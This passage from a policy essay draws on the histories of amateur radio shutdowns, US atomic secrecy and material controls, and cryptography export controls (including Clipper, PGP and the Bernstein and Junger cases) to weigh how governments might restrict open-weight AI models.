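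The amateurs relied on components that they could not have developed themselves. The war had sped up the development of vacuum tubes, and companies first sold powerful transmitting tubes to amateurs in March 1921. The amateurs found a use for them that experts had dismissed, much as fine-tuners do with base models they cannot afford to train.

The 1912 limit was therefore based on a bad forecast. A government that allowed open models only below some level of ability would also be forecasting how far hobbyists could improve them. Being wrong about short waves did little harm, because the government and the companies could start using them too. If fine-tuners found a way to give a permitted model a dangerous ability, the danger would remain even if the government could use the same method.

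### The second shutdown

The Army kept a network of amateur radio operators from 1925 to 1941, the subject of Hedberg's monograph *The Army Amateur Radio System*. Yet on December 8, 1941, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) suspended all amateur operation for the rest of the war (Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, *FCC Suspends All Amateur Radio Use During Wartime*).

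The FCC made a few exceptions for defence work, and its monitoring stations received lists of the approved operators by teletype. It was also well equipped to catch unapproved operators. TIME's *Radio* reported that the commission had at least one monitoring station in every state, each with a truck or other mobile unit, and had silenced several hundred illegal transmitters in 1941.

The armed forces again took many of the people whose stations had closed. About 15,000 amateurs were serving by 1942, according to *Surfin*, a column ARRL publishes on its website. The whole country had 17,000 licensed amateurs at the start of 1930, before a decade of further growth. These recruits were available because Congress and the amateurs had got the hobby reopened in 1919. If the first closure had become permanent, few civilians would have spent the next two decades teaching themselves radio.

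At the League's urging, the FCC also created the War Emergency Radio Service to provide local communication during air raids and natural disasters. The Office of Civilian Defense (1943) recommended it to every community. The FCC licensed communities instead of individuals, though participants still needed their own amateur licences. By the end of 1944 the service had about 5,000 transmitters under 250 licences, according to OnAllBands, an amateur radio site. It helped during floods in 1942 and the Atlantic hurricane of 1944, but never had to report an air raid.

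This was a little like the licensed fine-tuning that Forethought suggests for a single AGI project. Skilled people could keep using their skills, but only inside an approved organisation and for approved purposes. When the FCC exempted some amateurs from the shutdown in December 1941, it still forbade them casual conversation. Such an arrangement preserves some of a hobby's public usefulness but very little of the freedom to experiment, which had produced the shortwave results. The service ended in 1945, and amateurs began to return to the air that year.

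### What carries over to downloaded weights

A radio transmitter reveals its position whenever it transmits. Monitors in two or three places can each measure the direction the signal comes from, and the transmitter is where the lines cross. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer sends out no comparable signal. The largest open models are harder to hide because most people would have to rent the chips to run them, but a small model can run without an internet connection.

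Running weights privately is therefore closer to listening than to transmitting. The Navy banned listening in 1917, when an ordinary receiver needed a long outdoor wire that police could see from the street. Nobody knows how many people kept hidden sets, so it is hard to judge how well the listening ban worked. By 1941 millions of households owned radios, and the FCC closed amateur stations but did not try to stop the public from listening. Open models have already spread far beyond a few thousand enthusiasts, so banning their private use seems more like banning listening in 1941 than in 1917.

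Publishing a fine-tuned model, on the other hand, is a lot like transmitting. The developer has to put the file where strangers can find it, so officials can find it too. A government could probably end most open sharing of models while barely affecting what people do with the copies they already have. That would ruin an ecosystem that depends on sharing, but it would do much less to hinder a terrorist group or a foreign intelligence service, which doesn't need to publish anything.

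Open weights have only a partial equivalent of the licence records, because nobody needs a licence to download them. Hosting sites have some information about their account holders, but they can't trace a copy that one person gives to another on a disk. Companies are much easier to find, and most would obey a ban because they have lawyers to advise them and property to lose. As in Buffalo, the people missing from the records would be the hardest to reach, and unlike radio operators, they would not give off a signal.

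The closures were also easier to accept because people expected them to end. Amateurs kept their sealed equipment, many had war work that used their skills, and the 1912 Act tied the president's power to an emergency. A restriction on open weights could also be temporary if it lasted only until defenders were ready, but they might never be ready for biological weapons. Fine-tuners asked to wait indefinitely would have less reason to cooperate, and the Navy's conduct in 1919 would give them grounds to doubt even a promised end date.

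A sealed or dismantled radio station is also harder to replace than a confiscated file. An owner whose station the police dismantled in 1917 needed parts, space and an antenna to build another, whereas someone who expects a ban on model weights can make ten copies the evening before. If officials can neither detect an activity nor seize every copy of what it uses, they have to look for something scarce that they can control, such as the physical material it requires.

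## Atomic energy: secrecy by law and control of material

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and producing it takes large industrial plants. After the Second World War, the United States tried to control both this material and the knowledge of how to use it. These peacetime rules determined what people outside the government's programme could do, so they matter more to open-weight developers than the wartime effort invoked in calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

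### Physicists start the secrecy

Scientists were the first to keep nuclear research secret. From 1939, Leo Szilard, a physicist at Columbia University, pressed his colleagues to hold back papers on splitting uranium, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American nuclear secrecy. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead.

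Secrecy also revealed information and slowed the work. A Soviet expert noticed that American journals had almost stopped publishing on the atomic nucleus and concluded that the government had classified the field. In 1945 Szilard told the Senate that the project could have had bombs before the invasion of Europe if it had let research teams know about each other's work. He had resented the rules and so was not a neutral witness, but other scientists on the project complained about them too.

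### The monopoly of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put nuclear work under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission took ownership of all fissile material in the country, including any that private laboratories later produced. It also owned every production plant except research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run the Commission's plants under contract. They could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer more than a trivial amount of it.

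Congress wanted private research to continue. It told the Commission to distribute enough fissile material for "widespread independent research", in amounts too small for a weapon. The Commission could also supply radioactive by-products to hospitals, researchers and industry. It had to recall material from anyone who broke its safety rules or used the material for an undeclared purpose. Industrial uses of fissile material needed a licence, which the Commission could revoke at any time. Before licensing a new kind of use, the Commission had to report on the likely effects and wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days.

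The Act also created a category of secret information called restricted data, which covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material to generate power. Restricted data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists until officials decide to release it, whereas other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. The rule applies even to private work, so a physicist working alone, without government money, could write something that he had no right to show anyone and perhaps no right to keep. Passing restricted data on with intent to injure the United States carried a maximum penalty of death.

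An early draft of the bill left basic science free and restricted only the related techniques. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and the final Act covered both. Legislators today would have the same difficulty writing a law on dangerous AI research, because largely the same methods are used to fine-tune harmless and dangerous models.

For years, private parties mostly did what the Commission asked. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s, at the Commission's request, four companies gave up private research on gas centrifuges, which are used to enrich uranium. But European firms kept developing centrifuges, and in the 1970s A. Q. Khan took designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan.

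### Licensed reactors after 1954

By the early 1950s American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to share peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries. Congress therefore rewrote the law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private firms own reactors under licence, while the government kept ownership of the fuel. In 1957 Congress reduced the companies' financial risk by limiting what they would have to pay after a nuclear accident and authorising public money for part of the damage. In 1964 it allowed private ownership of the fuel, also under licence.

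Restricted data remained born classified, but the Commission could now release it if doing so posed no "undue risk", a looser test than the 1946 Act's. From April 1955 companies could apply for permits to see restricted data useful for civil purposes. Their staff needed security clearances, though a lower grade was enough for less sensitive material.

A private industry coexisted with a secret weapons programme on these terms, and the programme kept its monopoly on weapons. But the government knew who owned every reactor, could revoke their licences and had a say in who could read the technical literature. A regulated electricity company can work under those conditions, but it is hard to see how the thousands of people who publish fine-tuned models on Hugging Face could.

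Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, defended the policy of sharing in 1965. "Science cannot for long be kept under lock and key," he said, and if the United States refused to help other countries, they might turn to suppliers who asked for no assurances about peaceful use. Supporters of American open models make a similar argument about China. But Seaborg could at least attach conditions, because a reactor stays in one place where inspectors can visit it and its owner needs more fuel, whereas nobody can inspect every computer that holds a downloaded model.

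After India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, officials came to believe that information declassified since 1955 had done more than they expected to help other countries work towards nuclear weapons. In 1981 Congress gave the Energy Department the power to restrict some of that information again, but foreign scientists had already had years to read it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how much protection secrecy still gave. The "Nth country" was whichever country might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American records, has collected what is publicly known about the experiment. Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible nuclear weapon" using only public literature.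 Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid all classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that they couldn't learn from a committee member's surprised expression that they were on the right track. They also needed high-level security clearances, because anything they designed would be restricted data as soon as they wrote it down.

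The work took three years, though the laboratory had planned for one. In April 1967 the team put its design through a hypothetical test, and the laboratory judged the experiment a success. Dobson later recalled James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, telling him that the device would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Nobody built the physicists' bomb, so the claim rests on expert judgement. The original report included a critique by two experts, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, but the Nuclear Museum notes that censors have removed so much of it that its objections are unclear. Frank said the physicists were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and that not just any three could have done it. They also had advantages that the wartime scientists lacked, including twenty years of published physics and the knowledge that a bomb was possible.

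The experiment showed that two or three people could produce a design, but by the report's estimate, the plants for making the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

### The Progressive case

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Energy Department an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. The department replied that parts of the article were restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine refused, the government sued.

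Judge Robert Warren set out both sides' arguments in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government argued that some of it had never appeared in public, and that public facts can become restricted data when someone combines them into something dangerous enough. Applied to AI, the government's second argument would cover much open development, which often consists of combining published methods.

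Warren agreed with the government that the article contained important concepts that were not public. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and many skilled people, but he thought it could save a medium-sized country time in building one. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press but that the damage could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. He offered the parties mediation and, when that failed, issued a preliminary injunction in late March.

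People make the same argument for withholding model weights, which nobody can recall once they are released. The argument has some force, but it assumes that the ban prevents the harm. In this case the injunction bound only the magazine, its editors and Morland. Newspapers published the secret information, the government abandoned the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in MTSU's online legal reference. No higher court decided whether the government may censor privately produced restricted data, although courts later ruled on related questions about software code.

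### What secrecy and control of material each achieved

Secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear knowledge. Withholding the graphite paper may have caused a long delay, and Warren could point out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. But people rediscovered the ideas, pieced them together from public sources or stole them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the lesson for AI that the philosopher Toby Ord draws from the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. He expects that even with wartime security, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

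Control of material lasted much longer than secrecy. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and the usual count today is nine. No private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, although designs became much easier to work out. Treaties and alliances also helped, so control of material does not account for the whole difference. It also did not stop India from making the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

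### Are chips or weights like fissile material?

Like a bomb design, weights are information and easy to copy, but they are much more useful to whoever obtains them. Frank told officials that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts about a bomb, because so much of a designer's skill comes from practice. Someone who downloads weights doesn't need the developer's skill, because the model already works. They need only enough chips to run it.

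The Commission's practice of handing out small quantities therefore doesn't apply to open-weight models. A hospital could use up a radioactive isotope or send it back, and the amount it received was too small for a bomb. A government that published a small model would be giving everyone unlimited copies permanently, so it would have to be confident that the model was safe in any quantity and after any fine-tuning.

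A commenter on the forum post *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* defends the nuclear comparison by arguing that trained weights are the "hard part", which an adversary would want to steal. This is a good reason to guard a secret model's weights, but only until another developer publishes comparable ones.

Chips are a closer match for fissile material because they are physical, scarce and hard to manufacture. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) says the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power needed to build AI models. But in 1946 Congress could claim all fissile material because the government had produced nearly all of it, whereas companies already own most AI chips and use them for many purposes. The paper counts 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments.

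Nuclear regulators also have a fairly clear line to enforce, because a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade. There is no similar line between peaceful and dangerous AI, since a model that helps chemists find drugs might also help someone make a poison. A government controlling chips would mostly have to rely on quantity, and quantity affects different developers very differently:

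- The largest training runs need enormous data centres, with power supplies and construction sites that are difficult to hide.
- One of the 10,000-chip clusters that the ATOM Project wants for open base models would draw about seven megawatts before cooling, at up to 700 watts a chip. The chip seller and the power company would notice, but the building could look like any other data centre.
- Fine-tuning a small model can take a single machine.

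Chip controls modelled on the 1946 Act would therefore stop new base models but not most fine-tuning, much like the networking limits that Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

The government would also have to keep lowering the limit, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling as methods improve. By contrast, physics sets how much fissile material a bomb requires, and that amount has not changed much since 1945. A limit that kept an ability out of open models this year might not do so in three years, and repeated reductions would eventually restrict ordinary businesses and universities. Control of chips could lengthen a government project's lead, but probably couldn't preserve it for decades as control of fissile material did.

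### The case against nuclear analogies

American officials use the comparison freely. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are leading AI policy astray. For example, only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and the effects are immediate, whereas the head of an AI company can release a model on his own authority, and the harm comes later, through what large numbers of users do with it. She quotes two other experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a general capability that others can improve. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much power.

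Gibbons's examples are the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell access to closed models. Her point applies more strongly to open weights, because their developers can't revoke a dangerous user's access after release.

Adam Tooze, an economic historian, makes a different objection in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), arguing that the comparison with the Manhattan Project makes the present danger look tidier than it is. He thinks AI is new and unusual because it came out of private companies and the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. The Manhattan Project's planners didn't have to take the bomb away from an existing industry or from customers who relied on it.

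Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, gives the best reply. She accepts that the technologies differ greatly but finds that much of this research doesn't depend on their being alike. If a policy worked for uranium but would fail for AI, it is useful to find out why. The history of restricted data supports her, because studying it closely gives little reason to expect that a secrecy law would contain AI methods for long.

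Her defence works better for researchers than for politicians. A scholar who compares chips with uranium has to say where the comparison fails, while a minister who promises a new Manhattan Project is usually asking for money and speed. Gibbons's main worry is the effect on policy, and Hatz's review doesn't remove it.

Building an atomic weapon always required scarce material as well as secret knowledge, so a leaked idea did limited damage. The National Security Agency later tried to extend the "born secret" principle to cryptography through voluntary agreements with researchers, but anyone with a computer could use a leaked cryptographic idea.

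## Cryptography: from state secret to public software

In the early 1970s, governments did almost all advanced work on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, and they did it in secret. By 2000, anyone could download strong encryption software, and the United States had mostly given up trying to prevent this. This history is the closest precedent for open-weight AI because an encryption program, like a model's weights, is a file that people can copy for free and run in private.

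### GCHQ's secret lead

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces struggled to deliver keys to everyone who needed them. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he got his idea from a wartime report on telephones. The report described a scheme in which the recipient added noise to the line to hide the caller's speech, then subtracted the noise from what he heard. The two sides needed no shared secret, because the recipient took part in the scrambling. In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could be protected the same way, but his proof relied on tables far too large to build.

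Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined GCHQ about six weeks earlier, found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and sends out their product. Anyone can encode a message with the product, but decoding it requires the primes.

For example, if the primes are 3 and 5, their product is 15. To send the number 7, the sender raises 7 to the 15th power, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, 13. The recipient knows the primes and can work out the right powers from them. In this case, the recipient cubes 13 and divides by 5, leaving 2, then divides 13 itself by 3, leaving 1. The only number below 15 that leaves those two remainders is 7. An eavesdropper would first have to split 15 into its primes, which is easy here but extremely hard when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

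Ellis's colleague Malcolm Williamson wrote up another scheme in January 1974 and later devised a simpler one, in which two people each combine a public number with a private one, swap the results and arrive at the same secret key. GCHQ told its foreign allies about this work but didn't use it. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, the agency decided the special hardware would cost too much, when the whole purpose was to save money.

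Academics then made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in June 1976 and the simpler key exchange that November, three months after Williamson wrote it up. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) circulated RSA, which is essentially the method Cocks had found less than three and a half years earlier. Cocks learned of their work from an article in *Scientific American*.

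GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997, as NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* confirms. (The tribute credits Ellis with the 1973 method, but Ellis credits Cocks.) Nobody leaked anything, but GCHQ lost its lead anyway. An AGI project would presumably use its discoveries and so get more out of a lead than GCHQ did, but it still couldn't stop outsiders from having the same ideas.

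### Letters, secrecy orders and voluntary review

The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not used classified material but still regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, giving only his home address, wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that the society and its authors might be breaking arms export laws. The IEEE was about to hold a conference with more of Hellman's work on the programme.

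Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal. He told Hellman that the university would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him if he lost. On the lawyer's advice, two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, stood on the stage in October while Hellman presented their papers. The government did nothing. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative. His letter brought the research a great deal of sympathetic press coverage.

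In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that applying the export rules to privately developed cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. The rules created a prior restraint, meaning that people needed permission before they could speak, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* notes that they lacked meaningful safeguards. The office was still raising constitutional objections six years later, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), but the government kept the controls.

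Secrecy orders were a more forceful tool. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he explained the invention to anyone but federal agents. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests, the government withdrew both orders before the end of 1978. Such orders applied only to people who sought a patent, so they didn't cover someone who gave an idea away. People who publish model weights don't need a patent either.

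Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's new director, then sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The agency's history calls his bill "dead on arrival". He settled for asking researchers to send the NSA their papers voluntarily before publication. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases amicably with the authors. Davida, on the committee that designed the system, cast the only vote against it, fearing that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

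The system did not lead to that. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review note, judged it a failure, and Inman recalled that it "fell apart" after about a decade because uses of cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein had explained that it worked at first because the field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face counted about twice that many new derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models every day. A government could perhaps review the few strongest base models before release, but not what people do with them afterwards.

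### Keys short enough to break

The NSA was losing the argument over publication, but it had more success limiting the strength of the encryption products people bought. An encryption key is a string of bits (ones and zeros). If a cipher has no mathematical shortcut, an attacker has to try the keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and banks soon used widely. The NSA wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Inman, then the NSA's director, said in 1979 that accusations of tampering were "totally false". Declassified documents later contradicted him. He has since said that the aim was to protect companies from competitors, but not from a country with a serious code-breaking effort.

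In the mid-1990s, the government generally limited exported mass-market software to even weaker keys of 40 bits. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) calculated in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that a $400 add-on card could find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, at about eight cents a key. French students had already broken one in a few days on their school's idle computers. The paper recommended at least 75 bits for current use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. Longer keys added very little to the cost of a product.

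Officials continued to defend 56-bit encryption. In March 1998 a Justice Department official told a Senate subcommittee that decrypting one such message had taken 14,000 computers over four months, and that the FBI didn't have those resources. That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, announced that it had built a machine for less than $250,000 that decrypted such a message in 56 hours. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998) quotes the testimony and describes the machine as an ordinary personal computer attached to a large array of custom chips.

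The machine tried about 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, these are the times needed to try every key:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

EFF's machine found the DES key in 56 hours, after covering about a quarter of the possible keys. That was a little lucky, because a search succeeds halfway through on average, which would have taken nearly five days. Blaze and colleagues had expected $300,000 of custom chips to find a key in three hours. The machine was much slower, but Rambus' *DES Key Search* explains that most of EFF's budget went on research and design. Neither the luck nor the slower speed helped the government's case. In January 1999, the machine and a worldwide network of computers together found another key in less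 than a day (EFF, 1999).

The bottom row shows why the limits mattered to the NSA. A billion of these machines would need more than 100 billion years to try every 128-bit key, and a private citizen could use such keys on a home computer. No budget is large enough to overcome that, so an agency can only hope to find a mathematical shortcut, steal the key or exploit a mistake in the software.

The 56-bit limit was meant to keep encryption strong enough for business but harmless to the state. Cheaper chips made the limit useless within about twenty years. A capability limit on open-weight models would probably become useless sooner.

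### Clipper, the chip with a spare key

On April 16, 1993, the White House announced a different approach. The government would let people have strong encryption and export it, provided that investigators could get a copy of the key. The NSA designed the Clipper chip for this purpose. ACM (1994), a report from the main American computing society, describes the programme as voluntary.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found the flaw in the design. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains how it worked. Before two chips encrypted a phone call with Skipjack, a secret cipher with an 80-bit key, they exchanged a 128-bit block of data. The block held the chip's serial number, the key for that call (encrypted with a key unique to the chip) and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors or tampering. Agents tapping the line would read the serial number and take it to two government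 agencies, each of which held half of the chip's unique key. With both halves, they could decrypt the key for the call.

A chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid block, but the only part of the block it could check was the checksum. It couldn't check the serial number or the encrypted key because it didn't have the other chip's unique key. The checksum was 16 bits long and so had only 65,536 possible values, which meant someone could generate fake blocks and test them on a chip until one passed. A phone using that block could make calls to ordinary Clipper phones with full-strength encryption, and agents who intercepted the calls would recover nothing useful.

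NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* gave the government's reply: Blaze's method didn't expose anyone's conversations, and a 28-minute search was too slow for setting up a phone call. It added that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would more likely use a different device. This was true, and it was a worse problem for Clipper than the one Blaze had found, because Clipper was voluntary and its escrowed keys could only help the government wiretap criminals who chose to use it.

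Only AT&T brought out a full product based on the system, partly because the government promised to buy a significant number of the phones. The government eventually abandoned Clipper and published Skipjack in 1998. A plan to route AI users through approved, monitored models would run into the same difficulty as long as people could download others.

### PGP, Bernstein and Junger

People could already download an alternative to Clipper. In June 1991 somebody posted Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, on the internet. This free program by Philip Zimmermann, an American software engineer, let ordinary people encrypt their email, and later versions used a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys. The law classed the program as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a felony, as the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted* explained. Federal prosecutors began investigating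 Zimmermann in 1993. He said he hadn't posted the program himself.

Prosecutors dropped their investigation of Zimmermann in January 1996 and gave no reasons, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). One of them stressed that the law had not changed. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* quotes him as saying that anyone thinking of putting encryption online had "better check with the State Department first." Zimmermann had spent three years under threat of prison, which must have discouraged others, but by then people all over the world had PGP.

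Export rules treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of the textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not of a disk containing source code (the form of a program that people write and read) printed in the book. EFF published the design of its DES machine only on paper for the same reason. Two academics went to court over this distinction.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that the First Amendment protects source code because cryptographers use it to express scientific ideas. They also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for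 a final decision and provided no proper review by a court.

The panel's ruling was narrow. It didn't decide whether object code is speech, and it said that not all software counts as expression. It also left open whether the government could use a licensing system that limited officials' discretion and let applicants appeal to a judge. In September 1999 the full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing took place. The case went back to a lower court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it had no plans to enforce the new rules against Bernstein's work.

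Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code was mainly a working device. In April 2000 an appeals court disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code as a way of exchanging ideas about programming. This ruling still stands. But the court added that the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed that test.

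So no surviving appeals court ruling holds that the encryption controls were unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court never heard either case. The cases give even weaker support for protecting model weights, because both courts relied on programmers' ability to read source code and learn from it, and nobody can read a file of several hundred billion numbers. A court might protect weights for some other reason, such as researchers' need to study them. The export rules also exempt some "published" material, and whether this covers weights became an issue in the American controls of 2025 and 2026.

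### Why the government gave way

The government relaxed the controls in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, and companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for investigators to recover keys. Two years later the government dropped that condition. In January 2000 the Commerce Department removed the key-length limit for most sales abroad, though companies still had to submit products for a one-time review and could not sell to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea. The new rules also let anyone post publicly available encryption source code online without a review, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address.

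Bernstein's case probably contributed a lot to the new policy's exemption for source code, which gave people like him most of what they wanted. The White House announced the policy four months after his victory, and his supporters often credit the courts for it. However, no court had ordered the government to free commercial products, which made up most of the market. The government had also kept the old controls even though its own lawyers had doubted their constitutionality since 1978, so First Amendment concerns alone had not been enough to make it act.

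Foreign encryption products made the controls look pointless. EFF cited a survey from late 1997 that found DES in 281 foreign products and 466 American ones. A foreign bank that couldn't buy strong encryption from an American company could buy it elsewhere, as customers abroad can now do with AI models. But foreign products were already available when the government launched Clipper, so they can't explain why it changed its mind when it did.

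Growing demand for encryption best explains why the change came in the late 1990s. Inman says that in the years after his dispute with Hellman, strong encryption was available but hardly anyone outside governments wanted it. The web then created millions of users who needed to send credit card numbers safely, and a large industry that wanted to sell to them abroad. Foreign competition made the industry's argument for looser controls hard to answer. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen them.

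A more cynical explanation is that the agencies had found other ways to get at encrypted data, and there is good evidence that they had options. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a 1996 National Research Council report, lists several ways for the government to influence cryptography besides export controls and Clipper, including technical standards, research funding and its own purchases. The NSA had been commenting on research grants since the 1970s, though it let through the one Rivest used to develop RSA because his proposal was too vague for it to see the danger. According to documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the agency was spending about $250 million a year to weaken commercial products and standards. In 2014 NIST, the federal standards agency, withdrew a random-number generator that many cryptographers suspected of containing an NSA back door.

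These documents describe the agency's practice long after 2000, so they don't show that officials gave up the export controls because they expected to read encrypted messages by other means. It seems more likely that these methods made losing the controls tolerable. Hellman notes that users of good encryption often make mistakes that let an intelligence agency read their messages anyway, so publishing the mathematics took less away from the NSA than it had feared.

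The government later came to depend on public cryptography. After an open international competition to replace DES, NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians in 2000, and the NSA approved it for top-secret information in 2003. The state had tried suppression and lost much of its advantage to outsiders before it adopted their work. A government AGI project might similarly end up using open models for some tasks. But cryptography is an encouraging example partly because it mostly protects people, whereas an open model that can find flaws in software would also help thieves.

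### The cost of weak export keys in 2015

The export limits kept causing damage after the government dropped them. In the 1990s, programmers who wrote web software had to support weak keys for foreign users and strong keys for Americans. The limit for public-key methods such as RSA was 512 bits. These keys have to be much longer than those of ordinary ciphers because there are faster ways to break them than trying every key. Fifteen years after the rules changed, many servers could still use the weak option, usually without their owners knowing.

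In March 2015 researchers published the FREAK attack. It let someone who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website trick both into using a 512-bit RSA key. Breaking the key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing power, and the attacker could then read or change the traffic. Roughly a third of websites with valid security certificates were vulnerable at first, including the NSA's.

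In May another group published Logjam, which did the same to Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. Most servers with the weak option used one of a few standard prime numbers. After about a week of calculation on one of those primes, the researchers could break each connection that used it in around a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

Blaze and colleagues warned in 1996 that weak keys would harm foreign users. The FREAK and Logjam attacks also endangered Americans, whom the export limits were never meant to affect. Both attacks show how long it takes to remove an old method from the world's computers, even when everybody knows it is broken.

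### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers at the two companies found them separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so longer keys might not be enough to fix them. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

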